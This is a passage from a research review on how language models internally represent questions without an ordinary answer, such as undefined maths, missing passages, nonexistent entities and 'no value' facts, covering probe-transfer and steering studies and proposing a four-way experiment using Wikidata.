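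The signal doesn't come from chat training, since the direction separated the mathematical prompts in six base models with a mean AUROC of 0.977. Textbooks and programming forums contain many examples of undefined expressions and error messages, which may be enough for a model to learn the difference.

### Recognizing impossibility and refusing

Despite this strong hidden-state signal, four models tested on 50 impossible prompts per subject acknowledged the impossibility in only about 31% to 58% of their usable replies. The other replies gave answers such as "0" for an undefined cotangent. Every prompt began with "Answer concisely", which may have discouraged explanations, although the models could have answered "undefined" just as concisely.

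Du and Hu think the model has the information but doesn't pass it to whatever produces abstention, which they call a failure of routing. Earlier research had found a direction that controls whether chat models refuse harmful requests. Du and Hu computed this direction for each model from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, then compared it with the impossibility direction. The mean cosine similarity was 0.087, and no model exceeded 0.130 on either subject. These values are 2 to 13 times as large as those for random directions, so the two directions are slightly related but far from identical.

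The comparison depends on removing what answerable prompts have in common. Without this removal, the mean cosine across the full hidden states was 0.240, and it reached 0.781 for Gemma 3 4B on code. Du and Hu attribute about four fifths of the full-space overlap to variation in topic, format and sentence structure. When they removed this variation from both directions, the mean was 0.097, so treating the two directions differently doesn't explain the low figure.

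The low cosine probably explains less than Du and Hu suggest. The best reply to 84 ÷ 0 is that division by zero is undefined, which is unlike "I can't help with that". A model could handle every impossible problem correctly without using the direction for harmful requests. None of the 50 impossible prompts in any of the eight tests produced an explicit refusal such as "I cannot answer". When the models pointed out that a problem was flawed, they usually said why.

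Du and Hu therefore computed another direction from the impossible prompts alone, by comparing those where the model acknowledged the problem with those where it answered anyway. Its cosine with the impossibility direction averaged 0.40 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.59 over the six tests with the most thoroughly checked labels. This is better evidence that recognizing a problem is partly separate from saying so. However, the new direction was estimated from at most 50 prompts per test, and noise from such a small sample would also lower the cosine.

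Chat training seems to have little effect on how separately models represent impossibility and refusal. The cosine between the impossibility and harmful-request directions was, on average, only 0.037 higher in six chat models than in their base versions. It hardly changed in one 70-billion-parameter Llama pair, though the base version refused too rarely for the researchers to confirm that its refusal direction worked.

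### Steering towards "undefined"

To test whether models use the impossibility direction, Du and Hu added it to the hidden states for answerable prompts and subtracted it for impossible ones. They counted how often adding the direction made a model wrongly treat an answerable problem as impossible, and how often subtracting it made the model answer a problem it had previously recognized as impossible. From each rate, they deducted the rate for a random direction of the same size. The table shows the net effects, in percentage points, at whichever of four strengths worked best.

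| Model | Maths, adding | Maths, subtracting | Code, adding | Code, subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 33 | 38 | 35 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 17 | 48 | 35 | 40 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7 | 21 | 37 | 52 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20 | 42 | 22 | 24 |

Only Mistral 7B passed Du and Hu's threshold of 30 points in all four tests. Gemma and the larger Qwen model passed both code tests. Qwen3 14B failed both mathematics tests, although its impossibility direction was among the most accurate at detecting impossible problems. Evidently, a direction can detect impossible problems accurately and still be hard to use for controlling the model.

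This is partly because strong steering damages the text. At the second-highest strength, an average of 9.5% of Mistral's replies were garbled, compared with about 32% to 46% for the other three models. Steering in random directions caused similar damage, so Mistral may just tolerate interference better. The counts are also small. Mistral's 44 points on code correspond to a net change in 12 of 27 replies. Choosing the best of four strengths also somewhat inflates every figure.

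The labels add some uncertainty too. Language models helped label the replies using written rules, and the first author reviewed only the uncertain cases. A second check of the Mistral code replies rejected 10 of 37 apparent successes, mostly because the model had given an ordinary answer and then added an irrelevant warning. Rejecting them didn't change the best result for that test, but the Qwen3 8B replies had no second check.

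Still, steering along the impossibility direction produced statements that a value was undefined or that an expression would raise an error, and almost never "I don't know" or "I cannot answer". By contrast, adding the "unknown" feature that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 made that model say it didn't know. The experiments used different models and questions, so they don't prove that one model holds two separate markers. But for formal problems, at least in Mistral, the impossibility direction behaves much as an explicit marker for "there is no answer" should.

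The result didn't carry over to questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, where adding the direction raised abstention by only 4 to 24 points. The researchers couldn't properly test subtracting it, because the four models had correctly abstained on only zero, one, two and four of the prompts before the intervention.

### Impossible and inconceivable events

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines how models represent four kinds of sentences about everyday events. Such sentences are closer than arithmetic to a question about Einstein's capital city.

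| Kind of event | Example |
|---|---|
| Probable | Chilling a drink using ice |
| Improbable | Chilling a drink using snow |
| Impossible | Chilling a drink using fire |
| Inconceivable | Chilling a drink using yesterday |

The impossible event breaks a law of nature. The inconceivable one is a category mistake because the verb needs a physical thing to chill the drink with, and this makes it the closest of the four to an inapplicable property.

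For each pair of categories, the researchers averaged the differences between matched sentences' hidden states at the final full stop to get a direction. They then checked whether this direction ranked new sentence pairs correctly. The original sentences in all four categories were about equally rare in ordinary text, so a model couldn't sort them just by how often it had seen them.

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions matched or beat the usual alternative of comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the two sentences. They also generalized to new kinds of mistake. The original inconceivable sentences used an abstract thing where the verb needed a physical one, as in baking a cake "inside a sigh", while the new ones included sentences such as "The laptop bought the teacher", where the verb needs a living buyer. In smaller models, sentence probability distinguished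 inconceivable events from probable ones better than the direction did, which suggests that those models had no single direction for both kinds of mistake.

The distinction between inconceivable events and all others appeared in smaller models, earlier in training and in earlier layers than the other distinctions did. The distinction between probable and impossible events came next, followed by probable and improbable, and finally improbable and impossible. Inconceivable events may be easy to detect because they are category mistakes, whose words seldom occur together in those roles. A model could learn that pattern without learning why the combination makes no sense.

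The directions also reflected human judgements better than sentence probabilities did. For example, 5% of people said it was possible to clean a cloud. A classifier based on the directions from Gemma 2 9B predicted 9%, while the equivalent classifier based on sentence probabilities predicted 57%.

The comparison between impossible and inconceivable sentences matters most for inapplicable properties, but it is the least tested. Only one of the datasets contained both kinds, so Lepori and colleagues couldn't check whether the direction separating them works on other data. On a separate collection of 2,000 varied sentences, the direction's readings correlated with people's ratings of how easy a sentence is to imagine and whether it mentions physical objects or places. It could therefore represent concreteness, since "fire" is concrete and "yesterday" is not. Einstein is as concrete as France,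 so such a direction wouldn't help a model recognize that Einstein has no capital city. The researchers also report steering with the directions, but call this evidence preliminary.

### Sentences that are neither true nor false

If Strawson was right, a model needs a third verdict besides "true" and "false". Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neither True nor False* with a different kind of truth-value gap. Suppose a card shows five hearts and three are red. "The hearts were red" isn't true, since two aren't, but "The hearts weren't red" isn't true either. Many linguists judge both sentences to be neither true nor false, and ordinary adults often do too, whereas "All the hearts were red" is simply false.

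The prompt gives the exact number of red hearts, so no information is missing, and the researchers therefore offered the label "neither" rather than "unknown". They wrote 100 such scenarios and asked seven open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to label the positive and negative sentences in each. No model labelled both sentences "neither" in more than 15% of the scenarios, and the average was 5%. Models labelled the positive sentence "neither" in 40% of cases but the negative one in only 8%. Yet they were almost perfect on sentences with "all" and on groups in which every member was alike.

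Explaining the rule sometimes helped and sometimes made things worse. With the explanation, Yi-1.5, a Chinese open model, recognized the gap in 56% of scenarios, up from 1%. But Llama 3.1 8B called both sentences false in 99% of scenarios, up from 54%. When asked to reason step by step, no model recognized the gap in more than 3% of scenarios. In 92% of the explanations for calling the positive sentence false, the model had restated it with "all" or a similar word, which does make it false.

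A model might represent the gap internally and still write "false". Nakshbandi and colleagues studied only the models' answers and written explanations, so their results can't show whether this happens. Their study is also a narrow test of semantics, and "false" is a fairly natural answer to "The hearts were red" when two of the hearts are blue.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, looked for a third value in hidden states. They trained probes on 16 open models to classify statements as true, false or neither, and found a distinct signal for "neither". Their examples of "neither" include "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", in which both names are invented, so the signal could be the unfamiliarity signal that other studies have found for invented names. A sentence about red hearts contains nothing unfamiliar, so the probes' success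 with invented cities gives little reason to expect a third value for that sentence.

### Variables that may be empty

Programmers often have to handle missing values. Suppose a Python program looks up a customer's age and stores the result in a variable. If the lookup finds nothing, the variable holds `None`, Python's version of null, and adding 1 to it causes an error. A variable that might hold `None` is called nullable, and careful programmers check for `None` before using it.

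The check narrows the possibilities in the same way as learning more about a database null:

- before the check: {None, 0, 1, 2, …}, which corresponds to "no information"
- where the check finds a number: {0, 1, 2, …}, which corresponds to "unknown value"
- where the check finds none: {None}, which corresponds to "no value"

To write correct code, a model has to track these differences from line to line. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, the research group dmodel tested this with 15 short programs, comparing models of several sizes at different stages of training. The models first learned to handle nullable variables within a small stretch of code, where they met many of the requirements of Python's type checker (a tool that finds type errors without running the program). They learned later to follow how nullability passes from one part of a program to another.

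The researchers also trained a probe to predict from the hidden states whether the model treats a variable as nullable. They report that this internal distinction develops as models get larger and train for longer. The benchmark is small, with only fifteen programs, and a probe alone shows only that the information can be decoded.

A more basic objection is that the model is tracking syntax and doesn't understand what null means. Python programmers often mark a nullable variable with `Optional`, and checks for `None` tend to follow. A model that has learned this pattern will insert the check, but it would do the same if `Optional` and the check meant something else. On this view, understanding null requires knowing what happens when the program runs, and the model has seen only text.

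The objection is weaker than it looks, because training data includes records of programs running, such as error messages, logs and interactive sessions, as well as textbook explanations of why a program crashed. But the objection does identify a possible shortcut, which is to rely on a function's label instead of following its code. Researchers could test for this with a function that is labelled as returning a number but sometimes returns `None`. A model that relies on the label would treat the result as safe, while a model that follows the code would treat it as nullable. A second function, labelled `Optional` but always returning a number, would test the reverse case. Whatever the results, they would be more useful to a programmer deciding when to trust the model than a general verdict on whether it understands.

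### From type errors to ordinary things

Python errors are roughly comparable to the kinds of missing information in a database. Du and Hu report how well their impossibility direction detected each kind of error in eight models, four of which were also in the main experiment.

| Python error | Example | Closest kind of absence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined name | `undef + 1` | Nonexistent entity | 0.97–1.00 |
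| Missing attribute | `(5).append(1)` | Inapplicable property | 0.63–0.89 |
| Wrong type | `'hello' + 5` | Inapplicable property | 0.84–0.96 |
| Missing list or dictionary entry | `[1, 2, 3][10]` | No value | 0.58–0.98 |
| Division by zero | `1 / 0` | None | 0.98–1.00 |

The missing-attribute error is the closest match to Einstein's capital city, because numbers have no `append` operation for adding an item, as lists do, just as people have no capital cities. The direction detects this error less well than most of the others. It detects division by zero almost perfectly, but that error has no close counterpart among ordinary facts. The average of 0.939 therefore overstates the support for claims about inapplicable properties.

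Visible clues may explain much of the variation. A zero after a division sign is easy to spot, but nothing in `(5).append(1)` looks wrong to someone who doesn't know which operations numbers have. The mathematical results fit this explanation. The direction perfectly detected attempts to find the greatest common divisor of a whole number and an irrational one such as π, where the symbol itself reveals the error. It did much worse on matrices that have no inverse, with scores as low as 0.55, because recognizing them takes a calculation. But the low scores don't show that models fail to represent these errors, since a single direction was used for every category. A probe trained only on missing attributes might do better.

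A model could learn ordinary categories more easily than Python's types, because text constantly mentions countries' capitals and doesn't give physicists capitals. A direction for inconceivable events also appears early, even in small models, which suggests that models quickly pick up clashes between everyday words. The hidden state for "the capital city of Albert Einstein" therefore probably differs from the one for "the capital city of France". But the difference might mean only that the phrase is odd, which would also be true of a rare but sensible question.

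Questions about capitals would make a good test because they can distinguish a property that doesn't apply from one that applies but has no value. Countries normally have a capital, but Nauru has no official one. A researcher could take a direction that separates questions about the capitals of people from questions about the capitals of countries, and check whether it also separates the boiling point of Tuesday from the boiling point of ethanol. If the direction represents inapplicability, it should be strong for Einstein and Tuesday but weak for Nauru and for an obscure province whose capital the model can't recall. Adding it to a question about the capital of France should then produce the absurd reply that France is not the kind of thing that has a capital, rather than "France has no capital" or "I don't know".

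## Do different kinds of missing information share one internal signal?

Steering made Gemma 2 say that it didn't know and Mistral 7B say that a value was undefined. It remains unclear whether a single model has one signal for all the questions it can't answer or different signals for different kinds. Researchers test this by training a probe on one kind of unanswerable question and applying it to another kind without retraining.

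Suppose we train a probe to distinguish passages that answer a question from passages that don't. If the same probe, without retraining, also distinguishes solvable maths problems from ones that leave out a necessary quantity, the hidden states for the two tasks share some feature. That feature could be a signal for missing information, or a cue such as length or phrasing that differs in the same way in both datasets.

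A failed transfer is even harder to interpret. Suppose a toy model's hidden states have two numbers, one for missing information and one for how formal the question sounds. In the training set, unanswerable questions average 1 higher than answerable ones on missing information and 3 higher on formality, so a mean-difference probe has the direction (1, 3). In a second dataset, they average 1 higher on missing information but 1 lower on formality. Their average probe score therefore differs from that of answerable questions by 1 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = −2, so the probe tends to rank them lower and its AUROC falls below 0.5. The transfer fails even though both datasets contain the same signal for missing information, because the probe gives more weight to formality.

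### Passages that lack the answer

This line of research goes back to *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which used three datasets of questions about a supplied passage. In SQuAD 2.0, people wrote questions that a passage seems to answer but doesn't. Natural Questions pairs real Google searches with paragraphs, some of which lacked the answer in this study. MuSiQue questions require a model to combine several facts, and the unanswerable ones lack support for at least one of those facts. For each dataset and each of three models, the researchers trained a linear probe on 800 questions, half of them unanswerable, using the last layer's hidden state for the first token of the reply.

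The probes' F1 scores ranged from 75.5 to 90.4. Probes on the first layer, which represents words without their context, scored at most 48.4. On Natural Questions, Google's Flan-T5 almost never abstained when given an ordinary prompt (F1 of 5.7), but the probe on the same model reached 86.1. The probe was therefore not just detecting refusals the model was about to write. Mentioning in the prompt that a question might be unanswerable raised the model's own score to 85.6.

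When Slobodkin and colleagues applied each probe to the other two datasets, its performance dropped but stayed well above that of the first-layer probes. They also altered the first token's hidden state in another Google model, Flan-UL2, so that no linear probe could recover whether a SQuAD question was answerable. The model's F1 for recognizing unanswerable questions fell from 50.1 to 31.2, while its F1 on answerable questions fell only from 94.1 to 91.8, so the change did little general damage.

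Some transfers fail only because the cut-off is wrong, as Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026) showed in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*. They computed mean differences in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B and kept the direction that most increased the probability of the word "unanswerable". In Llama, the MuSiQue direction already ranked SQuAD questions well, but its F1 was 51.0 with the original cut-off and 82.5 with a new one. Choosing a new cut-off takes labelled examples of the new kind, which a real system may not have. The labels are also imperfect, and 26 of 100 misclassified questions the researchers examined had the wrong label.

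Lavi and colleagues then tried the passage directions on two sets of questions that come without a passage. SelfAware mixes ordinary factual questions with questions that have no agreed answer. CREPE contains real Reddit questions, some of which rest on a false presupposition. With new cut-offs, F1 was 71 to 79 on SelfAware but only 59 to 62 on CREPE. A flaw in SelfAware makes it hard to tell whether the higher score is evidence that missing passages and known unknowns share a signal.

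### Three reasons for having no answer

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev et al., 2026) is the most systematic comparison so far. It uses two datasets for each of three reasons a question may have no answer.

| Reason | Datasets | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| The question omits something | SUM and UMWP | A maths problem without a necessary quantity |
| The passage omits something | SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue | A question that the supplied text doesn't answer |
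| Nobody knows | SelfAware and KUQ | "Did we invent math or discover it?" |

In the first two rows, information is missing from the input, and the third row contains known unknowns. KUQ's questions are about the future, unsolved problems, controversies and events that never happened.

Each dataset had about 600 questions, half of them unanswerable. The researchers ran the questions through six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Ministral and Granite families. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, then applied it unchanged to the other datasets.

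Tested on new questions from their own dataset, the probes had a mean AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model. Transfer between the two maths datasets ranged from 0.77 to 0.97, and between the two passage datasets from 0.77 to 0.90, in both directions and in all six models. Vocabulary is unlikely to explain this. SUM and MuSiQue consist of closely matched pairs, and a classifier that saw only word frequencies scored 0.24 and 0.48 on them. (The 0.24 is probably below chance because nearly identical questions have opposite labels.)

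Transfer between maths and passages was much less stable. The researchers tested each model at the layer where probes did best on their own datasets. When they chose that layer using four of the datasets, transfer between maths and SQuAD ranged from 0.66 to 0.94. Including all six datasets changed the layer in three models and widened the range to 0.38 to 0.94. Between maths and MuSiQue, it was 0.17 to 0.90. So even two kinds of information missing from the input don't reliably share a signal that a probe can detect.

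The known unknowns seemed to have a separate signal. A probe trained on SelfAware scored about 0.995 on SelfAware but only 0.46 to 0.57 on SUM. Before running the first tests, Kamiński and colleagues decided to call the signals separate if transfer between datasets averaged 0.65 or less, or fell at least 0.20 below the average within datasets. Four of the six models met this standard, two of them narrowly, and all six met it when the layer was chosen from the training dataset alone. But the standard applies to all of a model's datasets together, so meeting it doesn't show that the known unknowns are responsible for the result.

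### Are known unknowns really separate?

SelfAware and KUQ both take their answerable questions from collections of factual questions and their unanswerable ones from elsewhere, so the answerable and unanswerable questions differ in subject and vocabulary as well as in whether anyone knows the answer. The word-frequency classifier scored 0.94 on each dataset, and 0.89 to 0.91 when trained on one and tested on the other. Adding KUQ to the study therefore repeated SelfAware's flaw.

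A probe trained on either dataset may mostly detect philosophical or speculative wording, a confound like formality in the toy example. It would then be useless on a maths problem with a missing quantity, even if the model had a single signal for all unanswerable questions. Kamiński and colleagues tried three ways to check whether the separation is real.

First, they removed the influence of vocabulary. They fitted a formula that predicts a hidden state from the question's word frequencies, then subtracted the prediction:

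*r* = *h* − *ĥ*(words)

A probe on the remainder *r* still scored 0.81 to 0.92 within SelfAware, so the hidden states contain information about these questions beyond their vocabulary. But in three models, transfer from SelfAware to SUM rose from near chance to between 0.77 and 0.80, which weakens the case for a separate signal. A separate signal for known unknowns should also make a SelfAware probe transfer better to KUQ than to maths. With vocabulary removed from both comparisons, it transferred better to KUQ in four models, but the difference was only about 0.02 in three of them.

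The second check repeated the transfer from KUQ to SUM at another layer. The transfer score was above 0.65 in only one model at the layer chosen using six datasets, but in three models at the layer chosen using four.

The third concerned the angles between directions, which depend on how much each number in the hidden state varies. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (1, 3) have a cosine of 0.32 and look quite different. If the second number varies ten times as much as the first, dividing it by 10 puts both on the same scale. The directions become (1, 0) and (1, 0.3), with a cosine of 0.96. Whitening generalizes this step by equalizing the variation in every direction and removing correlations.

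The table gives the results of all three checks. The last two columns compare two angles: the angle between the known-unknown direction and the plane of the maths and passage directions, and the angle between the maths and passage directions. A positive number means the first angle is larger.

| Model | SelfAware to SUM | Same, vocabulary removed | KUQ to SUM, six-dataset layer | Same, four-dataset layer | Extra angle | Same, whitened |
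|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 5.2° | −2.1° |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 8.2° | −0.4° |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 5.8° | −1.8° |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 6.2° | −2.4° |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 15.9° | 0.6° |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 10.0° | 1.4° |

The extra angle was clearly positive in all six models before whitening, but afterwards it was clearly positive in none and clearly negative in three. No model passes every check. For instance, Granite's SelfAware probe transfers badly to SUM with or without vocabulary, but its KUQ probe does reasonably well at one of the two layers.

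The researchers call the question unresolved, which seems right. Subtracting word frequencies reduces the confound but may also remove part of the real signal, since a question's words make it unanswerable. Another correction would help less than a dataset that pairs each known unknown with an answerable question in nearly the same words, as SUM does for maths.

### From single questions to conversations

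People often describe a problem over several messages. In one conversation from the same study, a user says over four messages that she baked six trays of muffins, each tray holds 12, the muffins sell for $2 each, and she will give away a quarter of them first. Until the fourth message, the model can't work out that she will raise $108, because the input is missing information, as in an incomplete maths problem.

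Kamiński and colleagues built 423 such conversations, covering maths, short programs and descriptions of data, and labelled 1,661 points in them as complete or incomplete. In four models, they tested the probes that had been trained on single questions. In three of these models, the middle and late layers, where the probes had worked best, gave AUROCs of 0.20 to 0.55. The probes often rated complete conversations as less complete than unfinished ones. The first one or two layers did better, at 0.77 to 0.85, but partly because of surface features of the text. In 74% to 98% of conversations, the probe indicated completeness before the user had given enough information, typically one or two turns too early.

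New probes trained on the conversations scored 0.925 to 0.935, but relative position alone scored 0.934, because later points in a conversation are more likely to be complete. When the researchers compared only points at the same turn, the probes scored 0.76 to 0.86. A word-frequency classifier using the user's messages scored 0.79, about the same as the probes' average. The hidden states therefore contain the information, but the experiment doesn't show that they contain more of it than word counts do.

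The model's own replies may cause part of the mismatch, since single questions don't include any. Removing the replies raised the single-question probe's best score on Granite slightly, from 0.789 to 0.829. A probe that works on complete prompts may not work in a chat, even for the same kind of missing information.

### Invented names, false premises and ambiguity

Other studies have tested whether probes transfer to questions about things that don't exist. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, trained a probe on SelfAware in the smaller Gemma 2 model and applied it to factual questions about either prominent countries or invented ones. It separated the two with an AUROC of 0.76, and a probe trained on the countries scored 0.64 on SelfAware. The unanswerable questions in the two datasets share no vocabulary or genre, so some of this signal probably doesn't depend on wording. But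 the invented countries were also unfamiliar, so the signal may reflect unfamiliarity rather than nonexistence.

Wagner also applied SelfAware probes from five models to CREPE, where they scored 0.65 to 0.70. Probes trained on CREPE itself did little better, at 0.69 to 0.73. False presuppositions may be hard for any linear probe to detect. If so, the weak transfer that Lavi and colleagues found is little evidence about whether false presuppositions share a signal with other unanswerable questions. Unlike SelfAware, CREPE takes both groups of questions from the same forum, and a word-count classifier scored only 0.59 on it.

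Another of Wagner's tests compared known unknowns with ordinary facts that the model got wrong, which are roughly unknown values. The probe learned only from SelfAware questions that were unanswerable or that the model answered correctly. It then separated the unanswerable questions from the wrongly answered ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98, and placed the wrongly answered ones much closer to the correctly answered ones. A model may therefore represent "I lack this fact" differently from "nobody knows". But the questions a model gets right and wrong both come from the factual part of SelfAware, so a difference in wording between factual and unanswerable questions could produce the same result.

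Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, instead trained probes in Gemma 2 on SQuAD's questions about passages. They tested the probes on equations with an undefined variable and on questions about the age of an actor with either a famous or a made-up name. The probes were about 90% accurate on SQuAD. They did well on the equations at a late layer, less well at an earlier one, and badly on the actors. This would fit with information missing from the input and unfamiliar names having different signals, but the results varied considerably with the sample of SQuAD questions used for training. For each dataset, the researchers also found a sparse autoencoder feature with over 80% accuracy. The features that worked for the actors and equations at the earlier layer were not the ones they found by training on SQuAD.

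Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) come closest to a matched comparison in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*. They built pairs of questions that share a template and differ in one slot. One set includes a question about when the film *Casino Royale* came out, with and without the year 2006, which distinguishes it from other films of that title. Another set asks who wrote a novel that is either real or made up. A third contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones. For each set, they computed a direction in Qwen3 4B from 64 pairs.

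The cosine similarity was 0.163 between the ambiguity and fictional-entity directions and 0.190 between the fictional-entity and harmful-request directions. The hidden states have 2,560 numbers, so unrelated directions would typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. The directions are therefore related but mostly different. The steering results were consistent with this. Subtracting the ambiguity direction also reduced abstention on fictional entities, but it barely affected refusals of harmful requests. In one example, subtracting the harmful-request direction made the model name an actress for a character, though it had just answered that it couldn't recall the character.

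The shared part might represent the kind of reply the model is about to give more than the reason for it. Ambiguous questions, questions about novels that don't exist, and harmful requests have little in common except that a chat model should decline or ask for clarification. A direction meaning roughly "don't answer directly" would overlap with all three without representing missing information.

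Estimates of overlap also depend heavily on method. *U-Space* (2026) reports cosines of 0.51 to 0.65 between the directions for ambiguity, conflicting evidence and incompleteness, several times those found in Qwen3 4B. Shared topic and format may explain part of the difference, as they did in Du and Hu's comparison of impossibility and refusal.

Language models may handle even two kinds of vagueness differently. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) used made-up words that either had two unrelated meanings or named a general category. Naming the intended meaning of a word with two meanings shifted the hidden states, but naming a specific member of a category did not, possibly because the member was too similar to the category for the shift to show.

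A direction can also be specific to one dataset. In *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained probes on 16 datasets to predict whether a model's answer would be wrong. Most directions were nearly at right angles, and most probes did little better than chance on other datasets, although three maths datasets overlapped considerably. The probes predicted errors on answerable questions, but the results show why a transfer test needs at least two datasets for each kind of missing information.

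### Which cases researchers have compared

Most of these studies cover known unknowns and information missing from the input, probably because large datasets exist for both. Researchers have paid much less attention to the cases that database designers argued about.

| Cases | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Missing from the input and known unknown | Some transfer, but it depends on the layer and controls (Kamiński and colleagues; Lavi and colleagues) |
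| Missing from the input and nonexistent entity | Poor transfer (Heindrich and colleagues) and a small overlap between directions (Itai and colleagues) |
| Known unknown and nonexistent entity | Partial transfer, with fame uncontrolled (Wagner) |
| Unknown value and known unknown | Easy to separate, but the wording differs too (Wagner) |
| Unknown value and nonexistent entity | Partly separable, perhaps because of exposure (Brzezinka) |
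| No value, inapplicable property and nonexistent entity | One direction detects rough equivalents among Python errors, unevenly (Du and Hu) |
| Unknown value and either no value or inapplicable property | No direct comparison |

CREPE groups false presuppositions together whatever makes them false, so it doesn't fill the gap. Six searches of arXiv, where most of this research first appears, found no study that compares unknown value, no value, inapplicable property and nonexistent entity in the same model, though one may exist elsewhere. The comparison between "unknown value" and "no value" matters most, because a model should say "I don't know" in the first case and something like "he never married" in the second.

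### A direct four-way test

Such a test could use the same question, "Who, if anyone, was the spouse of …?", for five kinds of subject. The phrase "if anyone" makes "nobody" a natural answer.

| Case | Subject | Where to find more |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Marie Curie | Ordinary Wikidata statements |
| Unknown value | A person who married someone whose name is lost | Wikidata's "unknown value" statements |
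| No value | Alan Turing | Wikidata's "no value" statements |
| Inapplicable property | Lake Geneva | Pairs that break the property's type |
| Nonexistent entity | An invented person | Invented names, checked against training text |

Wikidata has enough material for the third row. Razniewski and colleagues counted 20,600 "no value" statements in their 2023 survey of knowledge bases. One of these statements records that former German chancellor Angela Merkel has no children.

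The second row needs more care because many facts that Wikidata marks "unknown value" are really known unknowns. A model's own unknown values are facts that Wikidata records but the model can't recall. The experiment should include both kinds and check whether the model represents them similarly.

The third row also depends on what the model has learned. If it never learned that Turing was unmarried, the question about his spouse is still open to the model, like a "no information" null. The researcher should therefore first ask the model several times whether each person ever married. People it consistently and correctly describes as unmarried would form the main "no value" group. Unmarried people it is uncertain about would form a comparison group, in which a true "no value" signal should be weak.

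A probe could still cheat by detecting that Lake Geneva is a lake or that Turing was unmarried. Pairing each subject with two properties prevents this. One can ask for the spouse and the maximum depth of both Marie Curie and Lake Geneva, so that each subject and each property appears once in a sensible question and once in an absurd one. Let *e* be +1 for a person and −1 for a lake, and let *q* be +1 for "spouse" and −1 for "depth". The property applies when *e* = *q*. Suppose a probe's score merely adds up cues from the subject and the property:

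score = *ae* + *bq* + *c*

The two sensible questions score *a* + *b* + *c* and −*a* − *b* + *c*, and the two absurd ones score *a* − *b* + *c* and −*a* + *b* + *c*, so both groups average *c*. Such a probe can't distinguish the groups on average, so success would require the hidden state to represent how the subject and property fit together. The design also balances answer types, since names and numbers occur equally often in both groups.

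The same method works for "no value". Merkel has a husband but no children, while Galileo had three children but never married. Asking about each person's spouse and children gives two questions with an answer and two without, and neither the person nor the property alone is enough to tell whether a question has an answer.

Invented people don't allow this, because they don't exist whatever the question asks. The researcher should check the invented names against the model's training text, as Srinivas and colleagues did, and add obscure real people and famous fictional characters to separate existence from fame. The other groups should also be matched for fame, since editors are more likely to record that a famous person had no spouse. Wagner used a similar control for questions about capitals, matching a subset by population. In that subset, a measure of prominence identified the unknown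 cases no better than chance, while the model's internal features identified them with an AUROC of 0.96, though from only 30 groups of questions.

Training a probe to separate each of the four cases from answerable questions, then applying it to the other three, gives 12 transfer tests. Training a probe to separate each pair of cases gives six direct contrasts. Every comparison should include a word-frequency classifier, and the probes should be tested on properties absent from their training data, such as employers and burial places.

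| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| All the transfers succeed, and the direct contrasts stay at chance | The model has one general signal for questions without an ordinary answer, and no linear trace of the reason |
| The transfers and the direct contrasts both succeed | The model has a shared signal and also represents the reason |
| The transfers fail, but the direct contrasts succeed | The model has separate signals, provided that each probe works on new examples of its own case |
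| Unknown values transfer to invented people but not to Lake Geneva's spouse | One signal tracks failed recall or unfamiliarity, and something else tracks clashes of type |
| Probes for the other cases rate "no value" questions as answerable | The model may treat "nobody" as an answer |
| Even the probes for a single case fail | No linear signal exists at that layer and token, though one could exist elsewhere or in another form |

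Steering would then show whether the model uses any of these signals. Adding a "no value" direction while the model processes the question about Curie's husband should make it answer that she never married, whereas adding a general signal would more likely make it answer that it doesn't know.

The fifth result could look like a failure even when the detector is working correctly. Since "no value" counts as complete knowledge, a model that has stored the fact that Turing never married may process the question about his spouse much as it processes the one about Curie's, with "nobody" in place of "Pierre Curie". A detector for unanswerable questions would then give the question a low score. That score would be correct if the model goes on to say that Turing never married, but if it names a spouse instead, the detector would have missed the error.

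## What do probes for knowledge and truth measure?

A model that names a wife for Alan Turing, who never married, is wrong about someone it has plenty of information on. Researchers who train probes to catch errors usually pool such mistakes with guesses about people the model has no information on, and report a single score. Critics give two reasons to doubt that a high score shows the model represents the limits of its knowledge. The probe may detect only whether the model is recalling something, not whether the answer is true. It may also add little to what the model's visible output already reveals.

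### Errors that look like recall

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. If a model has no information about Brenda Johnston, it might guess that she was born in Portland. This is an unassociated hallucination, since nothing stored about Johnston produced it. An associated hallucination comes from a strong but misleading link. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because so many texts mention the two together.

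To sort real errors this way, the researchers took 12,293 facts from Wikidata about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and birth dates. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B completed prompts such as "The name of the spouse of … is". For each wrong answer, the researchers blocked attention from carrying information out of the person's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. If they changed more than the average for correct answers, the researchers counted the error as associated. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Many correct answers also fall below the average, so a name can still influence an "unassociated" error.

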